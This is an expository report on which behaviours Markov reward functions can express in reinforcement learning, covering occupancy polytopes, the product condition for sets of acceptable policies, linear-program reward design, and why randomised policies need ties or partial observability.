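# What reward functions can and cannot express in reinforcement learning, and when randomised rewards are needed

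## What it means for a reward to express a behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. The designer writes the reward and leaves the agent to learn the behaviour. Whether she can get every behaviour she might want this way is partly a mathematical question, and it has exact answers for small, well-defined problems.

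### States, actions, reward and value

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a start state. As an invented example, suppose a robot starts in a workshop whose door locks behind it when it leaves. The states are the workshop, where the robot can stay or leave, and the yard outside, where it can only wait. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Here they are all 0 or 1, since leaving always leads to the yard and nothing leads back. The reward assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. An MDP without its reward is called an environment.

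A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The designer could reward the robot for each step it spends in the workshop, but not for leaving on exactly the tenth step, unless the state included a clock.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, such as "always stay". A stochastic policy gives probabilities, such as "toss a coin at every step and leave on heads". The *value* of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from the start state:

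V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot stays, the policy "always stay" has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Assuming one fixed start state loses no generality, because a designer who wants a random start can add a first state from which every action leads to a start state drawn from the desired distribution.

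### Alice and Bob

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents the designer's problem as a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind and must convey it through reward alone to Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he receives. Her own idea of the task can take any form, such as a phrase like "balance this pole" or the winning positions on a chessboard, to use the examples in a DeepMind summary of the same title (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021). Alice may also know every detail of the environment, while Bob learns about it only by acting in it. The thought experiment distinguishes the task from the signal used to convey it, in this case reward, which people often conflate with the task itself.

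Much of the field proceeds as though reward could always express the desired behaviour. The *reward hypothesis*, which Abel and colleagues credit to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) reads it broadly as advice that the field will advance fastest by concentrating on problems with one objective, and narrowly as a claim that a single reward function suffices for any problem an intelligent agent might have to solve. The claim is in dispute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the requirements that goals must meet for it to hold, without affirming or rejecting it.

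One can ask a narrower question without first deciding what a goal is. Suppose that, in a finite environment, Alice states the behaviour she wants as a policy, a set of policies or a ranking of policies. Is there a Markov reward that gets Bob to behave that way? Abel and colleagues give several reasons for restricting Alice to Markov rewards. Other disciplines, including economics, treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs. Rewards on whole histories are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Finally, most of reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards.

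The narrower question also leaves out how fast Bob learns. A reward can define the task, and it can also provide what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs", small rewards along the way that help the agent find a good policy sooner. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the reward in a way that can greatly speed up learning without changing the set of optimal policies. *Expressivity* concerns only whether a reward can define the task, so a reward can express a behaviour perfectly and still be a poor one to learn from. Practitioners often worry more about learning speed, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) remarks that much of the history of rewards has had more to do with their computational convenience than with their expressivity.

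### Value as a sum over visits

A policy is an awkward object to reason about directly, because a change to one action probability alters which states the agent will later see. It helps to replace the policy by a record of where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of π assigns to each state s and action a the number

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1, so that each is a discounted share of time. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) interprets these shares as probabilities. If the agent is stopped at a random step, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t of stopping at step t, the occupancy measure gives the probability that it is in state s taking action a. Some authors leave out the factor (1 − γ), in which case the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) and nothing else changes.

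Value now follows in three lines, which Szepesvári sets out in much this form:

```
(1 − γ) V(π) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t E[ r(s_t, a_t) ]
             = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a)
             = Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) r(s, a)
```

The first line is the definition of value, the second writes out the expectation, and the third swaps the two sums and substitutes ν. If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s, a) stands for its average over the possible next states. The last expression is the inner product of occupancy and reward, which is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so if one occupancy lies halfway between two others, its value lies halfway between theirs for any reward.

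It is easy to misread this as the claim that value is linear in the action probabilities. For the robot, with γ = 0.9, it plainly is not:

| Policy | Stay in workshop | Leave | Wait in yard | Value if staying pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each step | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.91 |

The coin-tossing policy stays with probability one half, but its value is about 0.91, well below 5, because the robot soon throws heads and can never return. Its occupancy is the average of the other two rows with weights 1/11 and 10/11, and its value is the same weighted average of 10 and 0. To reach the halfway point, with a value of 5, the robot would have to stay with probability 10/11 at each step.

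### The polytope of possible occupancies

Not every list of shares is possible. The robot cannot spend all its time in the yard, since it starts in the workshop. The restriction takes the form of one equation per state, which Milosevic and Scherf derive by splitting off the first step from the rest of the run:

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in s. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, either by starting in s or by moving there after an action. For the yard, the equation means that the robot spends nine times as much of its time waiting as leaving, which matches the table.

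These equations, together with the condition that no share is negative, describe the possible occupancies completely. Any numbers ν(s, a) that satisfy these conditions are the occupancy of a policy that takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ν(s, a′). Szepesvári uses the same division to show that every policy with memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy, and so earns the same value under every Markov reward.

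A *polytope* is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, such as a triangle or a cube. The corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves both directions. First, suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy were a weighted average of two other policies' occupancies. Its entry is zero for every action it never takes, and two non-negative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. The other two policies must therefore avoid the same actions in every state the first one visits. They then behave exactly as it does, so all three occupancies are the same point, and that point is a corner. Conversely, every corner of a polytope is the sole maximum of some linear function, and a linear function of occupancy is a reward. Since every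 MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, the policy at that corner must be deterministic.

Deterministic policies and corners match one to one, except that several policies can share a corner if they differ only in states they never reach. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the match also holds when value is measured as the long-run average per step, assuming the process always settles into a single group of recurring states.

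A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of corners, so its value is the same weighted average of the corners' values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged. A reward defines a direction, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancies lie farthest in that direction.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, A and B. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing A, and its occupancy is the pair (p, 1 − p). The polytope is a line segment. If A pays 2, B pays 1 and γ = 0.9, the values along it are:

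```
 always B            coin toss            always A
  (0, 1)             (½, ½)                (1, 0)
    ●───────────────────┼───────────────────●
 value 10            value 15             value 20
```

The value rises steadily from left to right, so the policy at the right-hand end is optimal. Swapping the two rewards makes the policy at the left-hand end optimal instead. If the rewards are equal, the value is constant and every policy is optimal. These are the only cases, because a straight line over a segment can only slope up, slope down or lie flat.

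### Three senses of "express"

Suppose Alice wants Bob to follow one particular policy. The strictest thing she can ask of a reward is that this policy be its only optimum. Any agent that maximises the reward will then do what she wants, and she doesn't need to know anything else about how it works. Here, "express" used alone has this strict meaning, except that the definition ignores choices in states the policy never reaches. In one of the small environments that Abel and colleagues describe, for example, the agent never reaches the second of two states, so two policies that differ only there have the same value under every reward. That shouldn't count as a failure to express either policy.

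Alice could ask only that her policy be among the optimal ones, but this requirement is far too easy to meet. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so in this sense it expresses every behaviour, and Bob has no reason to choose Alice's policy over any other. Ties can also arise with less trivial rewards, as in a grid-world example from Wu and colleagues. An agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or to another worth 2. The designer wants it to pass through a certain square on the way to the lesser goal, and she can add at most 1 to the reward on that square. If she adds the full 1, both routes are worth 3, and the agent does what she wants only if it happens to break the tie in her favour. If she could add more than 1, she could make the route she wants strictly better.

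Still, ties are not always harmful. In a variant of the example, Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle, which opens a second route through the chosen square. No reward on that square can favour one route over the other, so neither can be the only optimum, but that doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about the square. She has a set of acceptable policies, and the reward should make all of them optimal and no others.

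In the third sense, a reward expresses what Alice wants if it ranks all policies as she does, so that one policy has a higher value than another exactly when she prefers it. Naming the best policy leaves much of this ranking open. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. Most designers would have a firm opinion about that, and it could matter a good deal if learning stops short of the optimum. Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. With one state and three actions, for example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and of 2, 0, 1 both make the first action best but rank the other two in opposite orders.

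In this third sense, nothing can be more expressive than a ranking of policies that Alice writes out. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares seventeen ways of stating an objective and finds limits in all of them except policy orderings, which can express every objective by the paper's definition. But writing out a ranking is infeasible in practice. An environment with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million, plus the stochastic ones. A reward on states and actions needs only forty numbers, but they determine the value of every policy at once, so Alice cannot raise or lower the policies one at a time.

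## Deterministic policies: which sets and rankings a reward can pick out

If Alice wants a particular deterministic policy, she can always write a Markov reward that expresses it. She gives Bob a reward of 1 whenever he takes the action that the policy names for his current state, and 0 otherwise. If Bob follows the policy, he gets 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can achieve. If he takes a different action in a state he visits, even occasionally, he loses some reward at that step and can't make it up later. The target policy is therefore the only optimal one, except that Bob's actions may differ in states it never reaches.

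For example, to make the robot leave the workshop at once, Alice gives it a reward of 1 for leaving and 1 for each step it waits in the yard. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 10 for leaving at once, 9 for staying one step first, and 0 for always staying.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) give the same construction with rewards of 0 and −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate conclude that expressing a single deterministic policy is a "rather trivial" problem.

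It is trivial partly because the reward just copies the policy, so Alice must already know what Bob should do in every state. In chess, she would need to know the right move for every position, leaving Bob little to learn. Designers usually want to reward a win and let the agent discover how to get one. The construction proves that a suitable reward exists for whichever policy the agent should discover, but it doesn't help Alice find that reward.

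Alice also can't control what Bob would do in states he never visits. Abel and colleagues count this as a failure of expression, while Bowling and colleagues reply that policies that differ only in such states are interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) excludes these cases by requiring that no acceptable policy have the same occupancy as an unacceptable one. Excluding them seems reasonable as long as Alice is right about which states are unreachable.

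Finally, the construction needs a reward that depends on the action, whereas designers often attach rewards to states alone. Suppose that at each step Bob chooses which of two rooms to be in next, and Alice wants him to alternate. If one room gives a higher reward, he does best to go there and stay. If both give the same reward, all policies tie. So no reward on rooms alone can make alternating the only optimal policy, but a reward of 1 for each change of room does. The rooms are an invented example, but *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) has a two-state example with the same pattern, in which either one action is the only best choice in both states or both actions tie in both.

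### Sets, policy orders and trajectory orders

A single policy is often more specific than what Alice has in mind, so Abel and colleagues let her state a task in more general forms.

She can give a *set of acceptable policies*, which is any non-empty collection of deterministic policies. A reward expresses the set in the *equal sense* if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other deterministic policy has a lower value. In the *range sense*, the acceptable policies may differ in value, but each must have a higher value than every unacceptable one. Any reward that works in the equal sense also works in the range sense.

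Alice can instead give a *policy order*, which ranks deterministic policies but need not compare every pair. Or she can give a *trajectory order*, which ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. To express a trajectory order, a reward must rank the sequences the same way by their discounted total reward. With a trajectory order, she could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

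The main theorem of Abel and colleagues is that, for each of these forms, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward that works. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, which Abel wrote with Mark Ho, informally restates the result for sets too strongly, as though every finite environment had a set that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with only one state, Alice can express any non-empty set of actions by giving a reward of 1 for the actions in it and 0 for the rest.

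### Choosing each action exactly once

The trouble begins with two states, which we call left and right. The deterministic policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is the action taken in the left state and the second is the action taken in the right. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. We assume that Bob visits both states whatever he does.

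Suppose some reward makes both 12 and 21 optimal. Action 1 must then be a best action in the left state, because 12 is optimal, and in the right state, because 21 is optimal. The policy 11 therefore takes a best action in both states, so it is optimal too, and so is 22 by the same reasoning. Alice cannot make the two policies she wants optimal without also making 11 and 22 optimal. As Abel and colleagues explain, a Markov reward cannot make the value of an action in one state depend on which optimal action Bob takes in the other.

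The argument extends to any number of states and actions. Every reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and the optimal policies are all the ways of picking one action from each set. Conversely, given any non-empty set of allowed actions for each state, Skalse and Abate assign a reward of 0 to allowed actions and −1 to the rest, so a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only allowed actions. If Bob always visits every state, a set of acceptable policies is therefore expressible in the equal sense exactly when it is a *product*, meaning that Alice can write it as a separate list of allowed actions for each state. "Use each action once" isn't a product, because what she allows in one state depends on what Bob does in the other.

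A picture helps with the range sense. Suppose for the moment that the transitions ignore Bob's actions, so that he spends the same share of time in each state under every policy. The occupancies of the four policies then form a rectangle:

```
   12 ●───────────● 22
      │           │
      │           │
   11 ●───────────● 21
```

Moving right changes the action in the left state from 1 to 2, and moving up does the same for the right state. A reward is a direction in this picture. In the equal sense, Alice needs a direction in which her policies lie farthest. This can single out one corner or one side. A reward that favours no action in either state picks out the whole rectangle. In the range sense, she needs a straight line that separates her policies from the others. Such a line can also cut off a single bad corner and leave three good ones, but it cannot separate one pair of opposite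 corners from the other pair.

| Acceptable policies | Number of such sets | Equal sense | Range sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two that share an action in one state | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two that differ in both states | 2 | no | no |
| Three policies | 4 | no | yes |
| All four | 1 | yes | yes |

So 9 of the 15 non-empty sets are expressible in the equal sense and 13 in the range sense. These counts are this report's own calculation.

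Let L1 be the reward Bob gets in the left state over the whole run if he always takes action 1 there, and define L2, R1 and R2 in the same way.

```
V(12) + V(21) = (L1 + R2) + (L2 + R1)
V(11) + V(22) = (L1 + R1) + (L2 + R2)
```

The two sums are equal, so 12 and 21 cannot both have a higher value than both 11 and 22. If any three of the values are equal, the fourth must be too, so sets of three fail in the equal sense. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports the same effect in another two-state environment. In the range sense, Alice can accept every policy except 22 by giving a reward of 1 for action 1 in either state, since 22 is then the only policy that gets no reward.

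The counts stay the same if Bob's actions affect the transitions, provided he still visits both states under every policy. The equations above may then fail, but the policy-improvement theorem can replace them. If a policy is suboptimal from some state, Bob can change its action in a single state and get a policy at least as good from every state. Any single change turns 21 into 11 or 22, both of which Alice has declared worse, so 21 must already be optimal. The same is true of 12, so all four policies are optimal, as before. The argument holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, consistent with a proposition of Abel and colleagues that changing either one would not make the task expressible.

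Rankings are harder to express than sets. In the rectangle, the best and worst policies under any reward that leaves no ties lie at opposite corners, with the other two in either order between them. Only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies are therefore expressible when transitions ignore actions (another original calculation). A preference between trajectories can fail for the same reason. Suppose Bob goes from the left state to the right one, and Alice prefers the two-step sequences that use each action once to the two that repeat an action. Taken together, the preferred sequences contain the same steps at the same times as the other two, so both pairs have the same total reward. Alice therefore cannot give both preferred sequences a higher reward than both of the others.

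In 2021, Abel and colleagues left a full description of the inexpressible tasks to future work. The product condition gives one for sets in the equal sense, and Miura gives one for the range sense. A reward can put all acceptable policies at or above a threshold and all unacceptable ones below it exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups of occupancies do not overlap. (The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages.) In the rectangle, the convex hulls of 12 and 21 and of 11 and 22 are the two diagonals, which cross in the middle.

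Miura also shows how an additional reward can help. With γ = 0.9, one reward gives 1 for each use of action 2 and another gives −1. Alice accepts a policy if it earns at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second, so its discounted use of action 2 must total between 2 and 8. In Miura's example, policies 12 and 21 pass, while 11 fails with a total of 0 and 22 fails with a total of 10. One reward with its own threshold for each unacceptable policy is always enough, because each of those policies is at a corner that a plane can cut off. But the thresholds also admit a policy that tosses a coin at every step, since its expected total is 5. Alice's set contains only deterministic policies, so she has not said whether she would accept this one.

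### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give another task that is easy to state in words. An agent on a grid, whose state is its current square, should always move in the same direction. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down.

Suppose the agent starts in a random square, so that every policy visits every square. If all four policies are optimal, every direction is a best action in every square, so any mixture of directions is optimal too. On a three-by-three grid, a reward that makes Alice's four policies optimal makes all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies optimal, including ones that send the agent in circles. The range sense doesn't help, because changing the direction in a single square of any of the four policies produces a policy that Alice rejects.

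The starting square matters more than the published accounts suggest. If the agent always starts in the centre of the grid and its moves never go astray, "always left" visits only the squares directly to the left of the centre, and each of the other three policies visits a separate line of squares. Alice can give a reward of 1 for any move from the centre, and then 1 for each move that continues outwards along the line or pushes against the wall at its end. The agent earns 1 at every step only if it chooses a direction and keeps to it. The four policies tie with others that differ only in squares the agent never visits, but the agent still does what Alice asked for. This construction does not come from any source. It works because the agent's position shows which way it first went, which is no longer true with a random start. The task is also easy for an agent that remembers its first move,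 or for one that sees a randomly drawn rewarded direction before it acts.

### Finding the reward, or proving that there is none

If Alice knows the transition probabilities of a small environment, she can use a computer to check whether her task is expressible. Once the occupancies are fixed, value is linear in the reward, so each of her demands is a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues combine these into a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which fast algorithms can solve.

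A set of acceptable policies would seem to require a comparison with every unacceptable policy, and there may be millions of those. It turns out that Alice needs to consider only the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The program for the equal sense is then:

```
maximise    ε
subject to  V(g) = V(g₁)        for every acceptable policy g
            V(f) + ε ≤ V(g₁)    for every fringe policy f
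```

Here g₁ is any one of the acceptable policies and ε is the margin by which they must beat the fringe. Alice also has to bound the rewards, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest possible ε is positive, the solution contains a reward that expresses the set; otherwise no such reward exists.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in the paper's *Appendix* that it is enough for every fringe policy to be worse than every acceptable one. Bob can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering the value. If he started from an acceptable policy and the optimum were unacceptable, he would have to pass through the fringe, which would lower the value. The optimum must therefore be acceptable. So if Bob starts from an unacceptable policy, he must pass through a fringe policy to reach the acceptable set. His starting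 policy is no better than that fringe policy, and is therefore worse than every acceptable policy.

With ten states and four actions, each acceptable policy has at most 30 fringe neighbours, compared with over a million possible policies. The paper's bound of one neighbour per action for each acceptable policy leaves out the number of states, but the method is still efficient. For policy orders and trajectory orders, the program has one constraint per comparison. The running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's specification, so it can still be long if she ranks a million policies.

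The equal sense depends on exact ties, which are easily broken. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that almost every reward has only one optimal pattern of visits. If rewards are drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability of a tie between policies that visit different states or actions is zero. Any small error in a reward will therefore tend to leave one acceptable policy ahead of the others. This does little harm if the errors in the policies' values are smaller than half the margin ε, because the acceptable policies still beat all the rest, and the reward then expresses the set in the range sense instead.

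The method also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Abel and colleagues prove this by encoding a version of 3-SAT as a reward-design problem. The problem in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list. In this version, each clause requires either that at least one of its three variables be true or that at least one be false.

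In the encoding, the agent makes one choice and then lands in a final state, so a policy is a single action and its value is the average reward of the final states it may lead to. Two final states, each with an action that leads to it, fix the rewards 0 and 1. Each variable gets two more final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to each with probability one half. Alice demands that this action be worth more than 0 and less than 1, which forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1. Each clause gets an action that leads to the "true" states of its three variables with equal probability. If the clause requires at least one variable to be true, Alice demands that this action be worth more than 0. If it requires at least one to be false, she demands that the action be worth less than 1. A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

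### One reward for several environments

Alice might not know which of several environments Bob will face. If the environments share the same states and actions, she can combine their constraints in one program, which will find a single reward that works in all of them if one exists. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

In the example of Abel and colleagues, Bob begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps him where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. Bob therefore ends up in state 1 if he does the task correctly, and Alice can express the task by giving state 1 a higher reward than state 2. In the other environment the effects of the actions are swapped, so the correct actions take him to state 2, which must now have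 the higher reward. No single reward function that depends only on the state can therefore express the task in both environments.

The proof covers only rewards on states, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action. Their task is not such a case, because Alice could give a reward of 1 for the right action in each state, and this works in both environments. More generally, if Bob always visits every state, any set that is expressible in the equal sense is a product, and a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest expresses it whatever the transitions.

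The suspicion is correct for policy orders, as another small original calculation shows. Suppose the transitions between the left and right states don't depend on Bob's actions, and Alice ranks 11 first, 12 and 21 equal second, and 22 last. For 12 and 21 to tie, the extra reward for action 1 in the left state, multiplied by the share of time Bob spends there, must equal the corresponding product for the right state. If he divides his time equally, the two extra rewards must be equal. If he spends two thirds of it in the left state, the extra reward in the right state must be twice the one in the left. Both conditions hold only if both extra rewards are zero, and then all four policies tie. Alice therefore needs to know how Bob's time will be divided before she can choose the reward.

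### How common are inexpressible sets?

Two-state examples might be contrived, so Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments. By default, an environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and a set contained two policies. They varied each of these settings, as well as the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. For each data point, they sampled 200 sets and used the linear program to find what fraction were expressible.

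In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More were expressible in the range sense than in the equal sense, as the definitions imply. The expressible fraction fell as the sets grew larger, and most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose, but the product condition gives a reason to expect the last one to hold more widely. If Bob always visits every state, two policies that differ in k states can both be optimal only if all 2^k mixtures of them are. With four states and three actions, only the pairs of policies that differ in a single state are expressible in the equal sense, which is 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs.

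These fractions describe sets drawn at random, which is not how designers choose tasks. A request such as "keep out of these squares and otherwise do as you like" is already a list of allowed actions for each state, at least when the agent's moves are reliable. The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible sets are not rare, but it doesn't measure how often a designer would want one.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the linear program produces. They used a textbook grid of four squares by three, with one wall, a goal and a fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. They counted two policies as acceptable, both very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent aims in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it onwards. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates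 how much each action is worth in each state, and compared the linear program's reward with the usual one of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Each of the 50 runs lasted 250 episodes of ten steps.

Agents trained with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, while those trained with the usual reward levelled off slightly short of a perfect match. The comparison favours the designed reward because it measures agreement with the policies that reward was built from, and Abel and colleagues add that neither reward's policies are necessarily better. The experiment does show that, on a grid this small, a reward computed only to define a task can also be quick to learn from.

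## Stochastic policies: why no fixed reward makes randomising strictly best

So far Alice has asked Bob only for deterministic policies. Miura notes that the acceptable sets of Abel and colleagues also contain only deterministic policies, so their counterexamples don't show whether a reward can express a policy that randomises. No reward can do this in an MDP whose state Bob can see, and an example with one state and two actions is enough to show why.

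### A 70/30 choice

Suppose Bob repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and Alice wants him to choose at random, taking A 70% of the time. Let A pay a, let B pay b, and let p be the probability that Bob takes A. Each step then pays pa + (1 − p)b on average, so the value of the policy is

V(p) = (b + p(a − b)) / (1 − γ)

As in the earlier one-state example, this is linear in p, so Bob should take A every time if A gives more reward and never if B does.

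Alice might try setting the rewards in proportion to the shares she wants, with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With γ = 0.9, Bob then earns 7 by always taking A, 5.8 by following her 70/30 rule and 3 by always taking B. Other fixed rewards also fail to make the 70/30 rule strictly best. She needs a reward for A that falls once Bob uses A too often, but a Markov reward for a choice doesn't depend on how often he has made it.

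The remaining possibility is a tie. If A and B pay the same, the 70/30 policy is optimal, and so is every other policy.

The problem remains if Alice accepts any p between 0.65 and 0.75. The value at any such p is a weighted average of the values at 0 and 1, so it can't exceed both, and no threshold on value separates the policies she accepts from the ones she rejects. A fixed reward can express "at least 70%" more easily. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives every policy with p ≥ 0.7 a value of at least 7 and every other policy less. But the best policy is then to take A every time, so this reward suits Alice only if she is happy with that.

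### The same argument with many states

With more states, value is no longer linear in the action probabilities, but it is still linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy reaches some state and takes two different actions there with positive probability, its occupancy measure has two positive entries for that state. The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so they have only one positive entry for each visited state. The randomising policy's occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average of several corners, rather than a corner itself.

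The randomising policy's value is the same weighted average of the corners' values. If it is optimal, every corner in the average must be optimal too, since a single lower value would pull the average below the maximum. So any reward that makes the randomising policy optimal also makes at least two deterministic policies optimal, along with all the mixtures between them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* likewise observes that whenever a stochastic solution is optimal, so is a whole line segment of other occupancies. Skalse and Abate claim that a reward can express any single policy, "at least as long as" the policy is stationary and deterministic.

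In the workshop example, a small change in reward breaks the tie. With the earlier numbers, staying forever is worth 10. If the reward is 10 for leaving and 0 for waiting in the yard, leaving at once is also worth 10, and so is tossing a coin at every step. If the reward for leaving is 9.99 instead, the robot should stay forever, and if it is 10.01, the robot should leave at once. No reward for leaving makes the coin toss better than both staying forever and leaving at once.

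The more a policy randomises, the more policies must tie with it under any reward that makes it optimal. If a policy reaches every state and gives every action a positive probability there, its occupancy lies in the interior of the polytope of possible occupancies. Expected return is linear in occupancy, and a linear function can reach its maximum in the interior only if it is constant on the polytope, so any reward that makes this policy optimal makes all policies optimal.

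### What a tie is worth to the designer

Under the weaker definition of expression, where the target need only be among the optimal policies, Alice succeeds if A and B give the same reward. But that reward also expresses a 30/70 split and always taking B, so Bob can't learn the target probability of 0.7 from it.

His behaviour instead depends on his learning algorithm. If he shifts p towards whichever action has given more reward, equal rewards don't move p consistently in either direction, so it stays near its starting point or drifts. If he uses Q-learning and takes the action with the higher estimate, small errors or a tie-breaking rule determine his choice, and he may well take the same action every time. Even if Alice started him at exactly 70%, nothing would correct him when he strayed. Raising the reward for A by a thousandth would make "always A" the only optimal policy.

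If Alice cares only about the reward, Bob loses nothing by not randomising, because some deterministic policy always earns as much as the best stochastic one. A fixed reward's inability to make randomising strictly best matters when Alice wants randomness for a purpose that the reward leaves out.

### Why a designer might want randomness

One such purpose is to be unpredictable. For example, thieves can plan around a guard who walks the same round every night.

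Another reason to randomise is to collect data. In *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards*, Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues (2023) consider a system that has to learn the preferences of many users from few observations of each, as a video recommender might. The users' preferences are related, so the system can fill in the ones it hasn't observed. But the standard methods need observations that are suitably spread over states and actions, such as a uniformly random sample. Nagaraj and colleagues report that getting this spread can require randomised policies even in simple MDPs. In the harder of their two settings, they search a class of randomised policies for one that maximises a function of the whole distribution of states and actions, an objective that an ordinary reward can't express.

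Fairness is a third reason to randomise. If two patients have an equal claim to one dose of a medicine, a coin toss gives them equal chances. But if the reward values the patients equally, the doctor could give the dose to the same kind of patient every time and earn the same reward as by tossing a coin.

Sometimes the designer only wants each action to be taken a certain share of the time, and randomising is a convenient way to achieve that. With many doses to give and a memory of past decisions, the doctor could alternate, and Bob could repeat a fixed cycle of seven As and three Bs. Neither method works for a decision made only once, or against an opponent who can learn the cycle.

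There are also reasons to avoid randomness, which Szepesvári remarks can be "too hard to sell" in practice. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and how to explain or reproduce it. Controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility, but not with accountability or explanation.

### Two states that look alike

The impossibility argument assumes that Bob can see the state. Agents often can't. For example, a robot's camera may show the same view in two different corridors. In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the current observation, so it must use the same action probabilities in states that produce the same observation.

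Here a fixed reward can make randomising strictly best. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states, one observation and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and pays R, while the other leaves it where it is and costs R. The action that works in one state is the wrong one in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

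| Behaviour | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and choose correctly | 1 at every step | 10 |
| Alternate the two actions (worst start) | −1 once, then 1 | 8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Repeat one action (best start) | 1 once, then −1 | −8 |

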